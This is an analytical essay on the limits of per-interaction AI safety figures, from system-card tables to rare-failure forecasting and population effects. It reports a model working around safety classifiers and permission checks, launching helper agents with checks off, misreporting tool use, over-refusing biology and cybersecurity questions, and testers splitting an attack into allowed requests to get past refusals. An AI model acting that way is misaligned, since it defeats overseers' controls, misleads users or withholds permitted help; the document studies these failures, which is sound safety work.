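# Why per-interaction safety statistics say little about the system-level outcomes of deploying AI

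## What do per-interaction safety statistics measure?

Developers of large language models publish safety figures when they release a new model. Most of these figures are rates per request, answer or conversation, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refused or how often it made something up. These are called per-interaction statistics. Many worries about AI concern system-level outcomes, which are effects of a deployment on a population, a market or an institution that no single interaction contains. Examples include whether students still learn to write and how courts cope when machines draft most of the filings. How relevant the published rates are to these outcomes depends on what the rates measure, and reading them takes some care.

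### A safety table

A developer reports a model's test results at release in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than two hundred pages, and two short tables in it cover ordinary harmful and harmless requests. One gives the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives no harmful help. The other gives the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that the model declines. Put together, for the four models with results in both settings, they look like this. (The API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other companies' software calls the model; claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat site.)

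| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The top left figure, 94.67%, is the share of responses in the API tests that Anthropic graded as not facilitating the harm the prompt asked for. The other 5.33% did facilitate it. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence, in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. On claude.ai the failure rate was 0.47%, about an eleventh as high, although the underlying model is identical. The difference comes from the system prompt, a block of standing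 instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions, whereas the API tests used no system prompt.

The system prompt even changes the ranking. Opus 5 does 1.67 percentage points better than Fable 5.1 on the API but about one point worse on claude.ai, so which of them is safer in this table depends on where the model runs. Companies that build on the API write their own system prompts, so neither column covers their products. The safety instructions also have a small downside here, since every model in the table refuses harmless requests more often on claude.ai than on the API.

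Anthropic ran the tests behind both columns without the additional safeguards it applies in production, such as automated probes that monitor conversations in real time and investigations after the fact. The rates therefore describe only the model and its instructions, and a user who seeks harmful help on the live service faces further obstacles.

### How a developer makes the number

A per-interaction safety score depends on how the prompts are written and what counts as a failure. Anthropic refers to its earlier card for Opus 5 for much of its method, but describes its multi-turn tests, in which a conversation develops over several exchanges. Internal policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objective and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user and writes the messages, so no human user takes part. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric specific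 to its risk area and reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Because the rubrics differ, Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. A new set of tests on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, so a score in that area is based on 160 conversations.

The grading matters at least as much as the prompts. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still counted them as failures because it deliberately grades strictly to see a wider range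 of problems. A needle exchange worker might have passed several of them. The influence tests also count partial help as harmful, even when the model doesn't complete the task. These choices are defensible, but a more lenient grader could report a higher pass rate for the same answers, so the 5.33% figure doesn't estimate how many answers would have hurt someone.

Since the choices change over time, rates from different cards aren't directly comparable either. The harmless response rate of 98.76% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 can't be compared directly with the 94.67% of a year later, because the 2025 test was in English only and Anthropic keeps revising its prompts and policy areas. These revisions mean that the same older model can receive a different score in each new card. Comparisons are sound only between models tested on the same version. On that basis,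 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than that of Opus 5, again mainly because of prompts about illegal substances.

Anthropic reports a margin of error beside each rate, ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1 on the API. That margin covers statistical noise within the test, but not whether the test prompts resemble what people type or whether a model acts the same way when it thinks it is being tested. The second problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is hard to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a figure from the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators had examined the model's internal workings during simulated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge concluded that awareness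 of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Those audits differ from the harmless-response test, so the 43% does not apply to the table above. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and that complaint applies widely.

### Rates with a condition attached

The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model avoids helping with. Calculating the share of all requests that end in harmful help also requires knowing what share of requests are harmful.

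*Share of all requests that get harmful help = share of requests that are harmful × share of harmful requests on which the model fails*

The table estimates the last factor for test prompts, but it doesn't give the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful and the model failed on live requests as often as it did in the API test, about 5 requests in every 100,000 would get harmful help. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about 53 would. The safety table would be the same in both cases. Estimating the total number of harmful responses would also require the volume of traffic and the failure rate on live requests, which may differ from the test rate.

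Some per-interaction safety statistics do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of tests called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built from difficult examples in real conversations where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI made these tests because its models had come close to the top score on earlier ones. It says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and repeats the warning for its tests on teenagers and on mental health. Choosing hard cases is sensible, because a test that every model passes is of no use for improving the next one. But the scores then depend partly on how hard the developer made the test, so they are mostly useful for comparing models on the same test.

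Honestly reported over-refusal rates for the same model can differ widely. In Anthropic's test, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API and 0.59% on claude.ai. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards, which pass certain queries to the older Claude Opus 4.8, trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests with much higher refusal rates. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of them, and the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

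These figures don't contradict one another, because each rate is calculated over a different set of interactions, with different layers of the product switched on. The 0.01% comes from the model without its extra safeguards, on prompts about sensitive but harmless subjects. The 5% is an upper bound on a share of live sessions, and it isn't strictly an over-refusal rate because some of the queries behind it were presumably harmful. The benchmark questions came disproportionately from fields that the safeguards monitor. A microbiologist and a novelist who used Fable 5 in the same week could have had entirely different experiences of it, neither of them close to the average.

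### Attempts, budgets and jailbreaks

Harmful-request tests mostly involve people, or simulated people, who ask directly for what they want. Jailbreak tests involve a determined opponent who tries to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The unit of measurement is harder to choose for these tests because an opponent can try again.

The simplest statistic is the proportion of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that a model refuses. OpenAI generated one such set using attacker models tasked with defeating earlier GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training, to check that a new model's refusals generalize beyond the attacks it was trained on. OpenAI notes that older models do badly on this test because the prompts were aimed at them. A similar caution probably applies to the large improvement OpenAI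 reports on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, where Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Both percentages measure refusals within that set, not the chance that a given attacker fails.

OpenAI's adaptive test comes closer to that. Its attackers read the model's replies and adjust over several turns. They have a budget of attempts, and a single lapse counts as a defeat for the model. The result is a curve of the model's success rate, which can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. The same card's results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent then reads, show how much the presentation matters. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries on average. On a benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one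 of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%. The attacks were different, so neither figure can be converted into the other, but a reader who saw only the first would think the problem was solved.

Anthropic also limits the effort allowed in its tests. Its automated attacker can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per session. The attacker is told when the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A program then checks whether it achieved a concrete goal. Human testers' limits are set in hours. The firm Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone in any task.

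It did report eleven possible breaks. Review found that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers produced one with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic adds that it expects less capable models could do as well unaided, so the episode is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is especially dangerous. It is better evidence about measurement, because a grader who reviewed the ten sessions request by request would have found very little to mark as wrong when what made them an attack was how someone combined the pieces.

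### Three ways to count a false statement

Hallucination, the habit of stating something false as fact, has no single rate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a results page from an independent testing firm, includes a test named AA-Omniscience among the ten evaluations that make up the firm's general index of model ability. In that test a model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or admit that it does not know. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

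*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions left unanswered)*

Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% on this measure, at its maximum effort setting, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

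The first of these figures is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of what the model says is false. Suppose a model is asked a thousand questions and gets 900 right, 60 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. A second model gets 300 right, 140 wrong and leaves 560 unanswered, so its rate is 140 out of 700, or 20%. The first model's rate is three times as high, but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of saying it doesn't know, when it fails to give a correct answer. That is useful, especially to someone who will ask it obscure questions, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user will encounter an error.

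OpenAI instead takes conversations in which ChatGPT users flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model, has the new model respond, and records whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI cautions that the rates will be much higher than in production, since every conversation in the sample had already gone wrong once. Anthropic asks factual questions without access to outside sources and reports a net score that accounts for both correct and incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and the net score barely changed. Whether that makes it more or less safe depends on what people do with the incorrect answers, which none of the three methods measures.

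### Outcomes that no answer contains

Per-interaction safety statistics do not measure dependence, for example. Suppose a student asks a model for help with every essay for two years. Each request is harmless, each reply is accurate and kind, and a safety grader would pass them all. Researchers could learn whether the student can still plan an argument alone only by following the student over time, preferably alongside similar students who had no such help.

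OpenAI reports a benchmark for emotional reliance, in which a simulated user holds long conversations with the model. The score is the share of the model's messages that do not violate policy. This test is useful because it can catch a model that encourages an exclusive attachment, but a simulated user has no friends, so the test can't measure whether real users withdraw from theirs. Many people could come to rely heavily on a model whose messages all comply with policy, and a model with a worse score could leave its users' lives mostly unchanged.

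Institutional change is even more removed from any single answer. Suppose that most job applicants begin to write their cover letters with a language model, and that every letter is truthful and well phrased. Employers used to treat a careful letter as a sign of effort, but now that anybody can produce one in a minute, they stop reading them and rely on personal referrals instead. Applicants without connections are then worse off, including those who have never used an AI system. A safety test would find no bad output in this case, and no user had bad intentions.

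*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh, Marchal et al., 2023) distinguishes three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers what the model and its technical parts output when tested in isolation. The human interaction layer covers what people understand, believe and do as a result of using the system. The systemic impact layer covers the effects of widespread use on society, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, evaluators can test whether a model produces false claims, then whether readers believe them, and then whether public knowledge or trust in the news deteriorates. Nearly all the rates above belong to the capability layer, where Weidinger and colleagues found most existing evaluation. That includes the emotional reliance benchmark, despite its subject, because no human takes part in the interaction.

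In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) classify the causes of harm rather than the tests. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend, and misuse occurs when someone uses it to do damage. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the faulty machine or the malicious person, and miss structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, without any one faulty output or malicious user. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to locate an adversary's missiles, a state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have reason to act earlier in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed. The cover letters are an everyday example of structural risk. In a system card, harmless response rates and jailbreak tests address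 misuse, and hallucination rates address a kind of accident, but it is hard to see how a per-answer rate could measure structural risk.

All this suggests that we can infer little about the system-level outcomes of deploying AI from per-interaction safety statistics, even accurate ones. This claim is stronger than the observation that the two are different. A thermometer reading is different from an infection, but doctors still find it useful because temperature tends to rise with infection. Similarly, if lower failure rates reliably accompanied less dependence or healthier institutions, the rates could serve as a surrogate measure, a quantity tracked in place of the outcome that matters. The claim holds only if that link is weak, unknown, or sometimes reversed.

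There is serious reason to doubt that the thesis matters much in practice, because per-interaction safety rates take little effort to measure, are repeatable, and give developers something to act on at once. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, received early access to OpenAI's model on October 26. It found that one early variant, running with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had behaved better in that configuration. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days later, on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the updated variant refused every request on the task. The public release followed on November 17. Variants with the full production safeguards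 had refused throughout, so the refusal count had exposed a real gap, but only in a backup layer. A study of how a model affects its users' skills or a profession's hiring could easily take longer than the model stays on the market, and might not give an engineer anything to change.

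## How far can a failure rate be scaled up to a whole deployment?

The obvious way to get from a failure rate to a total is to multiply. Estimating the harm that a deployed model does over some period takes four quantities:

*Expected harm = number of interactions × share that are risky × failure rate on risky interactions × average harm per failure*

A system card normally includes only one of these quantities, the failure rate, measured on test prompts. The developer can count the interactions and estimate what share are risky by sampling live traffic, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both started to do. The average harm per failure is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people do after the chat.

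Suppose a model handles a billion interactions, and one in a thousand is a request for harmful help. At the failure rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1, the model would give harmful help about 53,000 times on the API or about 4,700 times on claude.ai. Neither number measures harm, because a failure rate counts every failure equally. The replies about illegal drugs that Anthropic graded so strictly may do almost no harm on average, or even some good if a few readers inject more safely, while a single reply that gave someone real help with a weapon could do more harm than all the others combined.

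The number of failures predicted for a deployment depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sends the same prompts to a model many times, and multiplies the failure probability by the expected number of queries to forecast the number of failures. It uses three definitions of failure: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus anything else that isn't a refusal, and both of those plus gibberish. The forecast is proportional to the failure rate, so a definition that doubles the rate also doubles the predicted number of failures.

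A rate measured in live use already combines the share of interactions that are risky with the failure rate in those interactions. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean tens of thousands of cases in a billion completions. Anthropic adds that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own, which is relevant to how much harm each failure does but doesn't measure it.

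### What a clean test leaves possible

Some tests end with no failures at all, and multiplying by zero gives a misleadingly comfortable answer. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

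The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it when they read a report of zero complications or had not yet had a disaster themselves. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced.

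With no failures in 3,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. Over a billion interactions like the ones in the test, that would be a million failures. A million is the upper limit, and the true number could be far lower, or even zero. Larger tests have the same problem at lower failure rates. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in the simulation could still occur about once in every 18,000 tasks.

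Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead asks how often a model with a known failure rate would pass without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
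| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used test suite, has 520 adversarial prompts, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that fails once in 10,000 times would get a perfect score on AdvBench about 95% of the time, so a perfect score does little to distinguish it from a model that never fails. But Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether. A model that fails once in 100 times has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and most existing suites are at least that large. Meeting the same standard for a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 prompts.

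These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Test writers often produce prompts in families from a shared template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will tend to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 clean tests then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. (Kaur calls this substitution a first approximation, but the direction is certain.)

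Human attackers are a more extreme case. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. So the 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1 can't be counted as 6,500 tests in the rule of three. But one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable improve ninefold. Getting the same improvement from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. The campaign provides evidence about whether a skilled person can break the model, but not a failure rate that can be multiplied by traffic.

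A test that finds no failures also sets no upper limit on the failure rate for prompts unlike those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how accurate the imitation is.

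### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An upper limit is imprecise, and a developer would rather have an estimate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, propose a way to get one from a test in which nothing went wrong. Their method relies on the fact that a language model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that the model refuses once might get a harmful reply on the five-hundredth try.

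A query's *elicitation probability* is the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour when the query is run many times. Two queries can both end in a refusal when a tester tries each once, even if one would produce the behaviour once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each query in the test, which gives them far more information than a list of passes.

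They then look at the *extreme quantiles*, the top of the distribution. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q*(100) is roughly the level to expect from the most dangerous of 100 queries, and *Q*(100,000) from the most dangerous of 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate *Q*(100) directly and *Q*(1,000) crudely, but not *Q*(100,000).

To get there, they extend a straight line. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, predicts that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores will lie close to a line when plotted against the logarithm of *n*:

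*score of Q(n) ≈ c + d × ln n*

The team fits *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in the test, uses the fitted line to predict the score for a larger *n*, and converts that score back into a probability. The theory also allows two other shapes for the tail. The team chose this one, the Gumbel, by analogy with how models improve during training and because the line fits well in practice.

A straight line in these scores means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In an invented example, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.0045%, for which −ln *p* is 10, and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.091%, for which it is 7. The factor is therefore 0.7, and applying it twice more gives 4.9 and 3.43. The forecast is then 0.74% for the one-in-10,000 query and 3.2% for the one-in-100,000 query. A tester who tried 1,000 such queries once each would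 very probably see no failures, but in a deployment a hundred times larger, the worst query would cause a failure about once in every 31 attempts.

The last step is the *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when users send each query once:

*aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulation, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the extended line for extreme ones. This risk can be high even if every query is nearly harmless. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

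To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They treated small samples as the test and larger ones as the deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true risk. When they forecast the risk from the single worst query, 72% were that close across all settings, including tests with only 100 queries. The average error there was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are usually good, but some are useless, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

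The straight-line method did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve, and forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind. For aggregate risk, the average error from a 1,000-query test was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. A developer can treat a forecast this rough as a reason to investigate before release, but it's too rough to use for calculating total harm.

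Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, because calculating it doesn't require sampling replies. But real misuse can take many forms. A smaller experiment did sample replies. In some cases, no test query worked more than half the time but some deployment query did, and the forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

The main limits are that Jones and colleagues assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't choose queries at random. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. It is easy to extend a forecast to that scale, but checking it would mean generating millions or billions of queries, which they judged too expensive.

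Later researchers have mostly tried to measure the small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies more often, then reweights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates individual probabilities and suggests using them in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) surveys the field and separates work on rare inputs from work on rare replies to a given input, both of which occur in a deployment.

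### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to address the mismatch between test prompts and real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. The researchers used the share of replies showing a given kind of misbehaviour directly as a forecast of its share in live use. They didn't have to guess what fraction of requests is risky, because the sample contains risky requests in roughly their natural proportion. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

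The team also checked how well OpenAI's system-card tests with challenging prompts predicted live behaviour. Where the live rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison involved few categories (nine for GPT-5.4), so the 54% is imprecise. Still, the result suggests that multiplying a system-card rate by the number of users would give a poor estimate of failures across a deployment.

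The simulation's forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the live rate. They were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would behave like the last one, mainly because many rates hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was furthest off on calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from technical differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably fix.

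Failure rates also change during deployment. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of that variation. Multiplying a launch-week rate by a year of traffic assumes that the rate stays stable, which these data don't support.

Simulations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Even if the simulation produced no failures, the rule of three would still allow up to 3,000 in a billion conversations.

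### Per message, per user, per year

So far the unit has been a single query or reply, but people use these products for months. With a failure rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year, would meet about seven failures annually. If failures were independent, the same rate would mean that one such user in 50 would meet a failure on any given day, and fewer than one in a thousand would get through the year without any.

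An average of seven failures per user doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Every user might experience seven, or 1% of users might experience 700 each and the rest none. The second pattern is plausible when failures depend on the topic, because a person in trouble will keep returning to the same topic.

Even the denominator of a developer's failure rate can be unclear. Kaur discusses a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Out of 328 prompts, four drew a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The rate is 1.2% per prompt, but the rate per reply is unknown. It could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% if one bad reply was enough to flag a prompt.

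OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates distress in live traffic both by user and by message. The choice between these units affects how large a social problem appears.

| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans (definitions differ, see below) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
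| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of users is about 1.2 million people a week, which gives a very different impression from "0.05% of messages". The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a person counts once if any of their conversations that week contains a sign, no matter how many ordinary messages they also send.

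For suicide, the two shares also measure different things. The user figure covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. The message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators and includes suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages an affected person sends.

The weekly figure also isn't enough to calculate how many people are affected over a year. Assuming a stable set of users, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 52 times as much, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. Finding the true share requires following accounts over time.

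False alarms are another difficulty with rare events. Suppose 5 messages in 10,000 contain a sign of suicidal thinking, and a detector finds all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 105 messages, and about 100 of them will be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures it reports.

These rates measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. To work out its effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without it. Some would have had the same thoughts and told nobody, and others would have called a friend or a helpline. Some may have felt worse because of what the model wrote. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't isolate that effect, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. For a better comparison, researchers could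 follow similar people who by chance had access to different versions of the model, or to none, and count how many in each group later harmed themselves.

OpenAI also reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time in a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations for their high likelihood of drawing a bad reply, so the 9% failure rate can't be multiplied by the 0.05% of messages to estimate that 4.5 in every 100,000 get a bad reply. For live traffic, OpenAI reports that undesired responses fell by about 65%, but it doesn't report the starting rate. The experts who rated replies also often disagreed about which ones were bad, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77%.

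### Risk spread over several messages

Counting by message also assumes that a reader could tell from one message whether it was risky. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own and become worrying only in light of something the user wrote earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. A question about medicine doses might be one such case if the same person had written the previous evening about wanting to die. Someone who graded the messages one at a time would grade both the question and an accurate answer as harmless.

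OpenAI's remedy is safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the model can consult for a limited time when a serious concern arises. In internal tests across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within single long conversations, related training improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These tests were deliberately hard, so the gains can't be used to estimate how many people were protected. But they do show that the model handled the same kind of request better when it could take earlier messages into account.

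The failure rate may also change as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 occasionally helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Where this happens, single-message tests underestimate the failure rate at the fortieth message, and multiplying their rate by 40 won't correct the error. In such cases it is better to measure failures per conversation, or per person over several weeks, though either takes more effort and is more intrusive.

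### When multiplying is enough

In some deployments, a failure rate is nearly all one needs to estimate the total loss. For example, a retailer's chatbot might handle two million conversations a year. If customers ask for a price in 5% of them, the chatbot gets the price wrong in 0.2% of those, and the retailer loses an average of $40 by honouring each mistake, the formula gives 200 errors and a loss of $8,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the yearly count will rarely fall outside 170 to 230, so the retailer can budget for them and decide whether a better model is worth the money.

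This works because each loss is complete when the conversation ends, one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and the retailer knows what a mistake costs. Some AI safety problems nearly meet these conditions, such as an agent that occasionally deletes a backed-up file or makes an unauthorized purchase under a fixed spending limit. For these problems, a lower failure rate on realistic tests means proportionally less harm, and there is little reason to require a study of society-wide effects before acting on the test results.

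The estimate gets worse as those conditions weaken. If all the wrong prices came from one faulty table, the expected loss might still be $8,000 a year, but the retailer could go years without a loss and then lose a very large amount in one afternoon. For failures that help someone towards a weapon, nobody knows the average harm per failure to within a factor of a thousand, so a precise failure rate adds little precision to the total. For the student who got accurate, kind help with every essay for two years, the failure rate is zero, so the formula gives an expected harm of zero regardless of how many essays there were or whether the student can still write one alone.

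## Why can acceptable answers add up to a harmful result?

Adding up the effects of separate interactions assumes that the effects are independent. The retailer's wrong prices nearly met this assumption, because one customer's discount did not affect the next customer's. The assumption does not hold if failures are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together or to fall on the same people. It also does not hold if there is interference, meaning that one person's use of a system changes other people's outcomes. In both cases, a deployment can do harm that grading its answers one at a time would not reveal, even if every grade were correct.

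### When everyone makes the same mistake

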